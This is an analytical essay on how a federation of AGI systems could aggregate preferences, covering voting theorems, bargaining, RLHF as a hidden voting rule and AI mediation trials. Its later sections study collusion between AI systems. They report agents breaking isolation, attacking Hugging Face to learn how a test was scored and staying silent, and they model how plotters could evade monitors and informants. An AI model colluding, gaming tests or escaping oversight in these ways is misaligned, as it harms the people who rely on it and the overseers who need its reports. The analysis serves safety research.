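Cycles also disappear when members disagree about only one thing. Suppose the farmers want to pump 250 million cubic metres a year, the city 150 million and the town 80 million, and each prefers amounts closer to its own favourite. Then 150 million beats every other amount, because the farmers would join the city against anything lower and the town would join it against anything higher. But a real water policy also settles who pays and who gets the water in a drought. When options differ in several ways, majority voting usually has no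 stable winner.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns a fixed, finite group of voters who each rank the same options, and a rule that turns their rankings into one collective ranking. If there are more than two options, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
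- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of any two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.

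Majority voting fails only the second condition, and the Borda count, which gives an option points for its place on each ballot, fails only the last.

Because this limit is logical, even a superintelligent member could not find a rule that avoids it. But the theorem leaves open whether a federation can make good decisions. It doesn't apply to choices between two options, groups whose preferences are similar enough, or rules that use information about how strongly people want things. It also doesn't imply that a given rule will fail often. A federation could adopt the Borda count and accept that an option with no chance of winning will sometimes change which option wins.

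Members can also contradict themselves as a group when they vote on reasons as well as conclusions. Suppose the rules ban any project that is both dangerous and irreversible. One member thinks a project is both, another thinks it is only dangerous, and a third thinks it is only irreversible. By two votes to one, the members find that the project is dangerous, that it is irreversible, and that they should not ban it. Courts with several judges face the same problem. A federation would need to decide in advance whether its members vote on the reasons or on the conclusion.

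### Why a loyal member might lie

A member that faithfully serves its constituents may have a reason to misreport what they want. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no rule for choosing a winner from voters' rankings can do all of the following:

- accept every possible combination of rankings
- allow at least three different options to win
- always choose exactly one winner
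- avoid giving one voter the power to always get the best available result
- ensure that no voter can ever get a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with fifteen voters and four options, which I will label P, Q, R and S here.

One member's true ranking is P, Q, R, S. If it votes honestly, R beats Q by 52 points to 51. If it falsely ranks them Q, P, S, R, Q wins by 52 to 51. The member prefers Q to R, so the lie serves its constituents.

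The theorem implies that a voter can gain by lying in some votes, though not necessarily in all. To do so, the voter has to know roughly how the others will vote and then work out the best lie, which is very hard to compute under some voting rules. These obstacles would probably protect a federation less than they protect human elections, because AGI members might predict one another's votes well. Asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't help, since Gibbard proved a more general result that also covers scores. Drawing one ballot at random and following it removes any reason to lie, but a member that wanted something disastrous would sometimes get it.

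### Bargaining over three options

Members could negotiate instead of voting. Suppose the farmers' system and the city's system are considering three deals, and each side values a failure to agree at 0.

| Deal | Farmers | City | Sum | Product | Worse-off side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | **10** | 9 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 2.5 | 8.5 | **15** | 2.5 |
| Z | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 12.25 | **3.5** |

Both sides prefer any of these deals to none, and no deal is better than another for both of them. Utilitarians would choose X, which has the largest total. A rule that puts the worse-off side first, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, gives Z. The mathematician John Nash proposed maximising the product of the two sides' gains, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), which gives Y. Here *u* is what a side gets from the deal and *d* is what it gets without one.

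Whether the product rises or falls depends on the proportional change in each group's gain. Moving from X to Y cuts the farmers' gain by a third but multiplies the city's by 2.5, so the product rises. Moving from Y to Z cuts the farmers' gain by about 42% and raises the city's by only 40%, so the product falls.

Nash's rule also favours whoever can manage without a deal. If the farmers had private wells worth 5 to them, they would reject Z, and their gains from X and Y would shrink to 4 and 1. The products would then be 4 for X and 2.5 for Y, so the rule would choose X. Each side therefore has a reason to make a breakdown look worse for the other, which can turn bargaining into threats.

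### Comparing one group's gains with another's

The numbers in the table describe how strongly each side prefers one deal to another, but they don't show that one point means the same to a farmer as to a city resident. Multiplying all the city's numbers by ten would describe its preferences equally well. The sums for X, Y and Z would then be 19, 31 and 38.5, so the largest-sum rule would switch from X to Z. The worse-off side would get 9, 6 and 3.5, so the rule that protects it would switch from Z to X. The products would be 90, 150 and 122.5, so Nash's rule would still choose Y.

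The members have to assume that units of gain are comparable between groups if they want to add up gains, and that levels of welfare are comparable if they want to protect the worse-off group. Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense. But if either assumption is right, some rules meet versions of all his conditions, so a federation would benefit considerably from finding a defensible comparison.

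One approach is to compare things that outsiders can measure, such as income, health or litres of clean water. This works less well when groups value those things differently. A fishing town, for example, might value its river for more than the income it brings. Letting members report their own scores gives them a reason to exaggerate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a weakness of rules that add up strengths of preference.

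### How many votes each member gets

Voting weights can settle a decision before any debate starts. Suppose a federation has three member states and decides by simple majority:

| Basis for votes | State A | State B | State C | Who can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 60% | 30% | 10% | A alone |
| One vote per state | 33% | 33% | 33% | Any two |
| Computing power | 10% | 20% | 70% | C alone |

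Allocating votes by population treats people equally, but in this example B and C would never win against A. Giving each state one vote protects B and C, though each resident of C then has six times the say of a resident of A. Allocating votes by computing power might keep the strongest state from leaving, since it would give up little by joining. But it would also give every state a reason to buy more chips, and would leave poor countries with almost no votes.

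A member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its power. If three members hold 49%, 49% and 2%, any two of them make a majority, so the smallest has as much power as the others. A federation could require a majority of both people and states, which would prevent A in the table above from deciding alone. It should also attach votes to constituencies instead of AI systems; otherwise, a company could register ten copies of one model and get ten votes.

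### Vetoes and local autonomy

A veto protects a small constituency from ruin, but its effect depends on what happens when members disagree. If the valley's pumps keep running until every member accepts a limit, the farmers can drain the valley by vetoing every limit. If pumping has to stop until they agree, the fishing town can keep the pumps off by vetoing every proposal to restart them. Who sets the default may therefore matter more than who has the veto. Limiting vetoes to irreversible harms would prevent some of this obstruction, but members would then argue about which harms are irreversible.

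Even unanimous agreement can rest on mistaken beliefs. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, and two member systems could approve a risky contest for the same reason. A rule can also override unanimous preferences by accident. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that a broad class of methods for combining moral judgements can do this when they ignore the context in which people made those judgements.

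Local autonomy seems to avoid many of these disputes, since each community decides its own affairs, but the economist Amartya Sen showed that it can conflict with unanimity. In his example, two people, Lewd and Prude, disagree about a scandalous novel. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.

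In Amartya Sen's example, two men, Prude and Lewd, have one book that either of them could read. If each man decides what he himself reads, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, because Lewd wants to read it, and nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it, because Prude doesn't. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the ranking becomes a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can accept all possible preferences, avoid cycles, follow any preference that everyone shares, and give even two people one such protected choice each.

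Critics dispute whether Sen described rights correctly. The conflict he described also disappears if people care only about what they themselves read. But communities in a federation would often care about each other's choices, such as how their neighbours bring up children or treat animals. The federation would then have to decide whether an agreement that every member prefers can override a community's protected choices.

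### People without a representative

Bargaining rules count only the interests of the parties to the bargain. If deal Y cost a third group 20 points, the product of the farmers' and the city's gains would still be 15, and Nash's rule would still select Y. The third group might be refugees, children, people with no access to AI, or everyone not yet born.

If future generations have a seat, it is unclear how much weight it should carry. They could outvote everyone alive if each person had one vote, because there may be far more of them. With only one seat out of twenty, the other members could outvote them and use up resources they will need. A veto over decisions that would cause irreversible damage seems more workable than either, because their representative could, for example, block the draining of a valley's groundwater without also running its schools.

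Today's decisions also affect how many people will exist, whereas Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed group. If the systems simply added up everyone's welfare, they would prefer 1 billion people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, to 10 million people with a welfare of 50 each, because the totals are 1 billion and 500 million. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. One way to avoid it is to subtract a "critical level" *c* from each person's welfare before adding. If *c* is 5, the larger population's total falls to minus 4 billion and the smaller one's to 450 million. But somebody has to choose *c*, and people who don't exist yet can't take part in the choice.

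### A parliament of moral theories

People often disagree about what is right as well as about what they want. A "moral parliament" addresses this with delegates who represent moral theories instead of groups of people. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives an example in which people think there is a 40% chance that utilitarianism is correct and a 30% chance each for Kantianism and virtue ethics, so the theories get delegates in those proportions. If the utilitarian delegates wanted to replace humanity, the Kantians would firmly oppose them.

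The main alternative is to multiply each moral theory's rating of an action by the probability that the theory is correct, and add the results. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises this approach. Suppose theories with a combined probability of 99% rate an action at −10, and a theory with a probability of 1% rates it at +10,000. The expected value is −9.9 + 100, or about 90, so the action goes ahead because the unlikely theory uses much larger numbers. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes that the theories should vote, with each theory's influence depending only on how likely it is to be correct.

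If the delegates in a moral parliament vote, Arrow's theorem applies again, and a theory with 51% of the delegates would win every simple majority vote. Delegates could trade votes, so that those representing a minority theory win on the issues they care about most. People would still have to agree on how probable each theory is, which may be as hard as agreeing on the decision. A moral parliament is also a weak reason to prefer a federation of AGIs, because one AGI could simulate the whole debate.

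### The voting rule inside today's models

A single AI system has to combine conflicting preferences too. Developers commonly do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a "reward model" to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. They then train the AI system to produce answers with high scores.

The usual method assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer *y* to answer *z* is *σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where *r* is an answer's score and *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that with unlimited comparisons and no restrictions on the scores, this method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average success against the others equals its actual average success. A higher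 score always means higher predicted success, so the two rankings must match.

The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may suit a chatbot, but adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer wins. Suppose 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and someone then adds B′, a slightly worse paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below it. A still wins 55% of its comparisons. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of those with B′, an average of 72.5%, so B now ranks first. In a federation that used this rule, a member could promote its plan by submitting slightly worse versions of it.

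Some developers record only the majority's choice for each pair of responses before training, which discards the size of the minority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the voting rule inside such training a "hidden ballot". A federation could at least vote openly, so that the losing side could see how it lost.

A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, works directly from the pairwise preferences instead of giving each answer a score. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), it matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which assigns each option a probability and then picks one at random. In the valley's cycle, it would give the reservoir, the pipeline and the limit a one-third chance each. This treats the members equally, but residents might reasonably object to choosing their water supply by lottery.

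### Trials with AI mediators

The largest trial of AI mediation tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system then combined the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that can choose a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The group members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

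*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that the 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts that preference at just over 56%. Tessler and colleagues also report that groups were less divided afterwards, and that the findings held in a demographically representative British sample. The first statements gave majority and minority views roughly proportional weight, but the revised ones tended to give minorities extra weight.

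These groups were looking for a statement to endorse, and nobody stood to lose water or money if they failed. People may also endorse a statement because it is vague. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses critics who argue that people should be able to trace and contest how a system used their contributions, even if they endorse the result. Some people might not take part at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

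Better conversations don't always lead to agreement. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of an AI assistant that suggested messages during divisive political chats. The assistant improved the conversations and made people more willing to let opponents express their views, but it did not change their positions on policy.

An AI that prepares people for a negotiation could make agreement harder. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 36.6% of the AI's messages contained affirming content, compared with 18.9% of human mediators' messages. People who prepared with the AI then rated their issues as slightly more important on average, while those who prepared with a human rated them as less important. The researchers responded by instructing the AI to challenge people more.

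### Rules from the public, and AI delegates

Public input can produce rules that people accept, but it can be very slow. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States helped redesign the formula for allocating donated kidneys. The new formula weighs ten variables and won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the results in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, found that the projects shared several mostly unstated assumptions, and encouraged other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

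A website where AI agents deliberate for absent people may be the closest existing test of an AGI federation's procedure. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how each agent interviews its user, writes opinions on the user's behalf, proposes statements and ranks everyone's proposals. The site then uses the Schulze method to pick a winner from the rankings. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

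The agents wrote more similar opinions when they had not first interviewed their users about the topic. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity was 0.745 without a topic interview and 0.649 with one. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. This suggests that the opinions partly reflected the language model instead of the users, although only 33 opinions came from topic interviews.

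Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a final statement, and concluded that statements the agents recognised as their own tended to be too vague to act on. That conclusion depends heavily on which AI judge scored the statements. When a single model was told to write a specific statement, a GPT judge rated it as more representative of users than an ordinary AI summary in 26% of clear comparisons, while a Claude judge did so in 87%.

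Users could correct anything their agent wrote, and the site would immediately recalculate the result. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never checked.

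## Would the systems collude against people?

An aggregation rule can serve people only if the systems using it are trying to serve them. If the systems had other goals, they could approve each other's plans and overlook each other's faults while the votes and audits went on as usual. This would be collusion, meaning cooperation among AI systems against the people they should serve. It could defeat most of a federation's safeguards at once, because many of the auditors, judges and monitors would be AI systems too.

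### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. Cooperation requires some assurance that the other side will keep its promises, and superintelligences might get this by examining each other's code. People can't reason reliably about such code, so they couldn't take part in the deal.

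Yudkowsky gives the example of one AGI that wants to fill the universe with staples and another that wants to fill it with paperclips. These deliberately silly goals stand for any goal that leaves people out. Suppose people ask the first AGI to design a powerful new technology and the second to check the design for hidden dangers. The designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approved the design. If the checker could verify this commitment, it would gain more by approving the design than by reporting a problem. Yudkowsky concludes that sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as one agent, even if people think they are playing them off against each other.

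The systems might not need to be certain of each other's cooperation to collude. In a later online exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky suggested that each system could estimate how the others probably think, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. Suppose honest work is worth 1 to a system, a successful plot is worth 50, and a failed plot is worth −10 because people shut the system down. Joining a plot with a probability *q* of success is then worth 50*q* − 10(1 − *q*) on average, which exceeds the value of honest work when *q* is above about 18%.

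If people made honest work worth 20 to a system, the plot would need a 50% chance of success to be worth joining. But if success were worth 10,000, a 0.3% chance would be enough. Better treatment of honest systems would therefore help deter small plots, but probably not an attempt to take over the world.

### Why different goals leave room for a deal

Systems with different goals might still have reason to cooperate. They would be natural enemies if they were playing a constant-sum game, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only what another loses. In chess, for example, no deal between the two players can improve both their chances of winning.

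The situation of two AGIs that each want control of everything is different:

| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B takes control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total payoff is lower in the last row, so both systems can gain by avoiding that outcome. If they worked together to overpower people and then tossed a coin for control, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. Each would prefer even a 1% chance of control to being switched off.

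For the game to be constant-sum, B's victory would have to be as bad for A as A's own victory would be good. A's payoff would then be −1 if B won, and the coin toss would be worth 0 to A, the same as being switched off. The two systems would need nearly opposite goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible and making as few as possible. Yudkowsky doubts anyone could build such a pair with current training methods, which give developers only rough control over a system's goals.

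However, the table also allows a deal between one of the systems and people. If people could credibly offer A a payoff of 0.6 for exposing B, A would do better to accept than to toss the coin. Critics of Yudkowsky also argue that an alliance between AGIs with incompatible long-term plans would be temporary, and that a system partly aligned with people might prefer to side with people. They compare this to the Second World War, when democracies allied partly because they had similar values.

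Showing that the game isn't constant-sum therefore shows only that the systems could gain from colluding. To show that collusion is likely, Yudkowsky has to explain why AI systems would find it easier to make deals with each other than with people. He says they could verify each other's intentions, but nobody knows whether future systems will be able to. Today's language models consist of billions of numbers that even their developers can't interpret well.

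### Rivals who exploit a third party

A simpler version of the argument doesn't require systems to read each other's code. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* points out that powerful groups who hate each other often cooperate to exploit weaker ones. Oligarchs who fear one another can still plunder the same country, and colonial powers with a long history of war have divided up other people's land.

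In the essay's hypothetical example, two rival empires want the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. A member of the tribe offers to help one empire trap the other in exchange for protection. The offer is attractive, but the empires' diplomats meet each other far more often than they meet him. Between his visits, his chosen ally mentions the offer to the rival to win a concession on another matter. The rival then works out what he is planning and makes his ally a better offer. The empires end up sharing the territory, even though each would have liked to defeat the other.

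On this account, the powerful exclude the weak because they can negotiate with each other faster and in more detail. They don't need to be loyal to each other to do this. AGIs could have a similar advantage over people, since two of them might exchange thousands of proposals in the time a minister takes to read one.

History doesn't always go this way. Siam stayed independent between British and French colonies, though it lost territory to both. A weak party does better when its rivals distrust each other and it has something they can't simply take. People would start with control of the power stations, the chip factories and the off switches, which is a much stronger position than the tribe's. They would be wise to keep some of this control, because they would need it to bargain with the systems.

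### Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion

Drexler accepts that AI systems might collude, but thinks designers can make it very difficult. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints his list of paired conditions, which he bases on elementary game theory. The first two columns below summarise his list, and the last gives an estimate of how a typical AGI federation would compare.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | A typical AGI federation |
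|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Perhaps five to twenty members |
| Plots that survive a defector | Plots that need everyone | Depends on the voting rule |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Different constituencies, similar training |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Frequent negotiation |
| Repeated decisions, visible actions | One-off decisions, limited visibility | The same members for years |
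| Common knowledge of all this | Little shared knowledge | Published rules that everyone knows |

Drexler argues that practical designs tend to satisfy the conditions in the second column anyway. Developers want several systems competing to propose answers and several critics finding faults, because this improves quality. They give each component only the information it needs, which makes the whole easier to manage. They can also use a fixed model for a series of separate problems, so that it can't build a partnership from memories of earlier ones.

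This is a good argument for the systems Drexler had in mind, which answer questions or do limited tasks within his agency architecture. It is weaker for an AGI federation, because members that represent states or companies would have to talk to each other regularly, remember past agreements and understand the rules. A federation designed for good bargaining could therefore come close to meeting the conditions that Drexler says favour collusion.

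Yudkowsky rejects the list for a different reason. He thinks it is hubris to assume that people could prevent twenty systems far more intelligent than themselves from cooperating when all twenty would benefit, since the systems might think of a strategy people had missed. Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires "something like a theorem", and Yudkowsky answered that a formal proof was unlikely. He agreed that some possible groups of superintelligences would betray each other, but doubted that developers could reliably produce such a group.

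Yudkowsky and Drexler disagreed less about less capable systems. Yudkowsky accepted that developers might be able to keep relatively weak AGIs from cooperating, but asked how these would stop someone else from building stronger ones six months later. Drexler replied that people could use the weaker systems to design defences and test them against simulated attacks, and would have time to build the defences before the stronger systems arrived.

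Yudkowsky would rather have one AGI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem. He argues that systems whose job is to catch each other lying have to think about minds, enemies and deception, so if they decided to cooperate, they would already have the skills needed to plot against people. He still considers the narrow AGI dangerous, but somewhat less likely to end in disaster.

### How long could a plot stay secret?

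Suppose all twenty members of a federation learn of a plot, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If their choices are independent, the probability that none of them reports it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the members are copies of one system and always choose alike, the probability is 95%, the same as with a single member.

Most federations would fall somewhere in between. For example, if four developers each supplied five copies of one model, and all five copies chose alike, the twenty members would make only four independent choices. The table gives the probability that the plot stays secret.

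| Independent choices | 1% chance of a report from each | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 4 | 96% | 81% | 41% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 1% |

Rewards for informants work much better in a diverse federation. Suppose a reward raises the chance that a system reports a plot from 5% to 20%. If twenty systems decide independently, the chance that the plot stays secret falls from about 36% to about 1%. If the systems all decide alike, it falls only from 95% to 80%.

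Systems that aren't copies may still stay silent for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a popular training method has made every member loyal to the others, so that none would ever report, and a 50% chance that each member would independently have a 10% chance of reporting. Each member's overall chance of reporting is still 5%, but the chance that all 20 keep the plot secret is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 56%.

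The number of members the plotters need also matters. If a federation decides by simple majority, eleven of the twenty members could pass a dangerous plan. If the plotters approached only those eleven, and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting the plot, it would stay secret 57% of the time. Giving every member a veto over irreversible actions would force the plotters to approach all twenty, but it would also let any member block a good plan.

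A report helps only if people believe it. If officials acted on only half of the reports they received, they would fail to act on a plot known to twenty independent members 60% of the time, compared with 36% if they acted on every report. Officials might be especially sceptical when a member accused a rival, since it could have invented the plot to get that rival suspended.

The fixed 5% is probably the least realistic assumption. An intelligent plotter would try to predict which members would report it, and approach only the others. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences would do this so well that they would rarely approach an informant. The calculation is more useful for systems that can't predict each other well, including today's.

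### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large cybersecurity test on AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let the outside investigators work on its premises for six days.

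The agents were trying to pass a test, not to overthrow anyone. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were trying to find information at Hugging Face about how it was scored. The investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents, and 97 appeared to be seeking information about the scoring or access to it.

METR also found cooperation that went beyond self-interest. Agents divided up the work, shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and sometimes volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail. In the same sample of 100, 21 gave helping other agents as a reason to join the attack. This cooperation was far simpler than the bargain Yudkowsky describes, because the agents didn't prove their intentions to each other or agree how to divide the gains.

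Training may partly explain this. The essay *collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that developers create such loyalty when they train agents to work together on coding projects too large for one agent. It also calls it unnatural to expect AI systems to cooperate with people but not with each other. A researcher told METR that these agents had received some training in collaboration, but METR did not investigate whether that training caused their behaviour.

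The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched its transcripts, which covered around 1,300 agents, and found only three to six that considered alerting people. None of them did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few raised their concerns with the other agents instead.

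If each of the 700 attackers had independently had even a 0.5% chance of alerting people, the chance that at least one would have done so was about 97%. Either each agent's chance was lower than that, or their choices were far from independent. Probably both were true, since about 95% of the agents involved were instances of one OpenAI research model and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI.

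The attack is weak evidence about whether systems from rival developers, or systems that represent rival states, would collude, because these agents had similar training, similar tasks and a common obstacle. They also met most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion, including free communication and plots that survived when an agent defected. They colluded despite their number, which was the only condition clearly against them.

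According to METR, agents at other companies have also set up unauthorised message boards. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which covered another such board used by OpenAI agents, predicts that agents will create their own communication systems more often as they become more capable. A federation that relied on keeping its members separate would need to check continually that they were not communicating.

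The agents also sometimes restrained each other. Before emailing a real researcher to ask for access to private data, one agent asked the others whether they objected. Another vetoed the email, which it considered manipulative, and the first agent obeyed. But both were using systems without permission, and such objections rarely changed what the group did. Agents can hold each other to some rules while ignoring the ones that matter most to people.

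### How rivals raise prices together

Pricing experiments give better evidence about rivals, because firms competing for the same customers have partly opposed goals but can all gain if they all charge more. When firms do this without an explicit agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices for firms that sold competing products. Each program learned by trial and error, over hundreds of thousands of rounds, which prices earned its firm the most. The programs could see past prices but could not send messages. With two firms in the market, the firms earned about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over ordinary competition.

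The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, so the first gained little, and both returned to high prices over the next few rounds. Such retaliation is the sign of a real cartel, and the Cournot market experiment didn't test for it. The programs had learned to retaliate without being instructed to.

Adding firms weakened the collusion but did not end it. The programs gained about 64% of the extra profit a cartel would earn with three firms, and 56% with four. This fits Drexler's claim that collusion is harder with more systems, but it also suggests that going from two member systems to four would give only limited protection.

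Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went. GPT-4 is now old, so the exact results may not apply to current models. In the Cournot market experiment, which used newer models, pairs of models from different companies specialised about as much as pairs of the same model.

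These markets favour collusion because they have few firms, prices or outputs are visible, and the firms compete repeatedly, so each can reward or punish the other. A plot to take over the enforcement layer might offer only one chance, with no later rounds in which to punish a system that betrayed the others. The pricing results are therefore more relevant to repeated abuses, such as two member systems regularly approving each other's budgets, than to a sudden coup.

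### Would the systems report one another?

The Hugging Face attack is discouraging on this point, but none of those agents had the job of watching the others. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2024) tested an arrangement in which one copy of GPT-4 checked code written by another for hidden sabotage. To guard against the copies colluding, the researchers included some code they already knew was faulty. If the checker passed too much of it, they would know the checker was unreliable, whether or not it had meant to help the other copy.

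A federation could use the same idea to estimate how likely its members are to report a plot, by having one system invite others to join a fake plot and counting how many tell people about it. It could also send the same invitation to members from different developers to learn whether they tend to stay silent together. This would work only if the members couldn't recognise the test, and a very capable system might recognise it, report every fake plot and still join a real one.

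People can also give the systems more reason to report a plot. Competition authorities in many countries waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess, which gives each member a reason to confess before the others. A federation could similarly promise not to shut down or retrain the first system to report a plot. This would work only if the system believed the promise and people knew what the system wanted. It would also encourage false accusations. If each of twenty systems independently had a 1% chance of filing a false report in any month, people would have at least one to investigate in about 18% of months.

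Giving each member a way to contact people directly would be easier. Several agents in the Hugging Face attack saw no way to make a report, and a federation could easily remove that excuse. The reports should go to people whom no member system can block or impersonate, because colluding systems might otherwise start by compromising the reporting channel.

People would still often need AI to help investigate. In the METR investigation, the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably. The investigators found no specific case where it had lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed one. A federation could reduce this problem by assigning investigations to a model whose developer had no system involved in the case, though that model might share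 some of the same blind spots.

Restricting communication would probably make plots harder too, but a federation can't restrict it much if its members are supposed to negotiate. In the dry valley, the farmers' system and the fishing town's system might need hundreds of exchanges to find a fair plan for the water, and each exchange would be a chance to make a private deal. The federation could require the systems to negotiate in plain language, keep a record and have people approve the result. This would be slower, and it would protect people only as long as they could understand what the systems were agreeing to.

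## Would the systems fight, race or fail to coordinate?

AI systems that distrust each other are less likely to collude, but they are also less likely to keep agreements that people need. In the dry valley, the farmers' system and the city's system might each keep pumping because each expects the other to. The groundwater would then run out even though neither system wanted that.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when systems with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together. Conflict happens when systems with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and no worse for the others. This definition covers wars, lawsuits and overfishing. The paper also lists seven conditions that make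 such failures more likely, including private information, competitive pressure, feedback loops and difficulty making believable promises.

In a driving experiment on miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but more intelligent drivers would also have needed to talk first or share a convention, because intelligence alone wouldn't have shown either one which rule the other followed.

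Hammond and colleagues illustrate conflict with hypothetical AI assistants that book a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can decide later. Each user gains a little, but if everyone does this, nobody can find a table. They expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, but more capable systems could make conflict worse by pursuing their separate interests more effectively.

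### A race that neither side wants

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, develop new technology for rival states. Each can test its designs carefully or save time by being careless. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is careless** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being careless. If B is careless, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being careless. B faces the same choice, so both are careless and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

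Care can pay if the systems meet repeatedly. Suppose each is careful until the other is careless once, and is then careless forever. Let *δ* be the weight a system gives to the next round compared with the present one, which depends on its patience and on how likely another round is. Staying careful is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, or 3/(1 − *δ*). Being careless now is worth 4, followed by 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Staying careful is at least as good when

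3 ≥ 4(1 − *δ*) + 2*δ*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2.

A careless system gains one point now but loses one point in every later round, so the threat of those losses works only if the system values each round at least half as much as the one before it.

That threshold rises with the payoff from being the only careless system. If the payoff were 12 instead of 4, *δ* would have to be at least 0.9. A system that expected one careless step to put it permanently ahead might not be deterred at all. Care also breaks down if the systems know which round is last, because carelessness in that round can't be punished later. Both systems would be careless in it, which removes the reason for care in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

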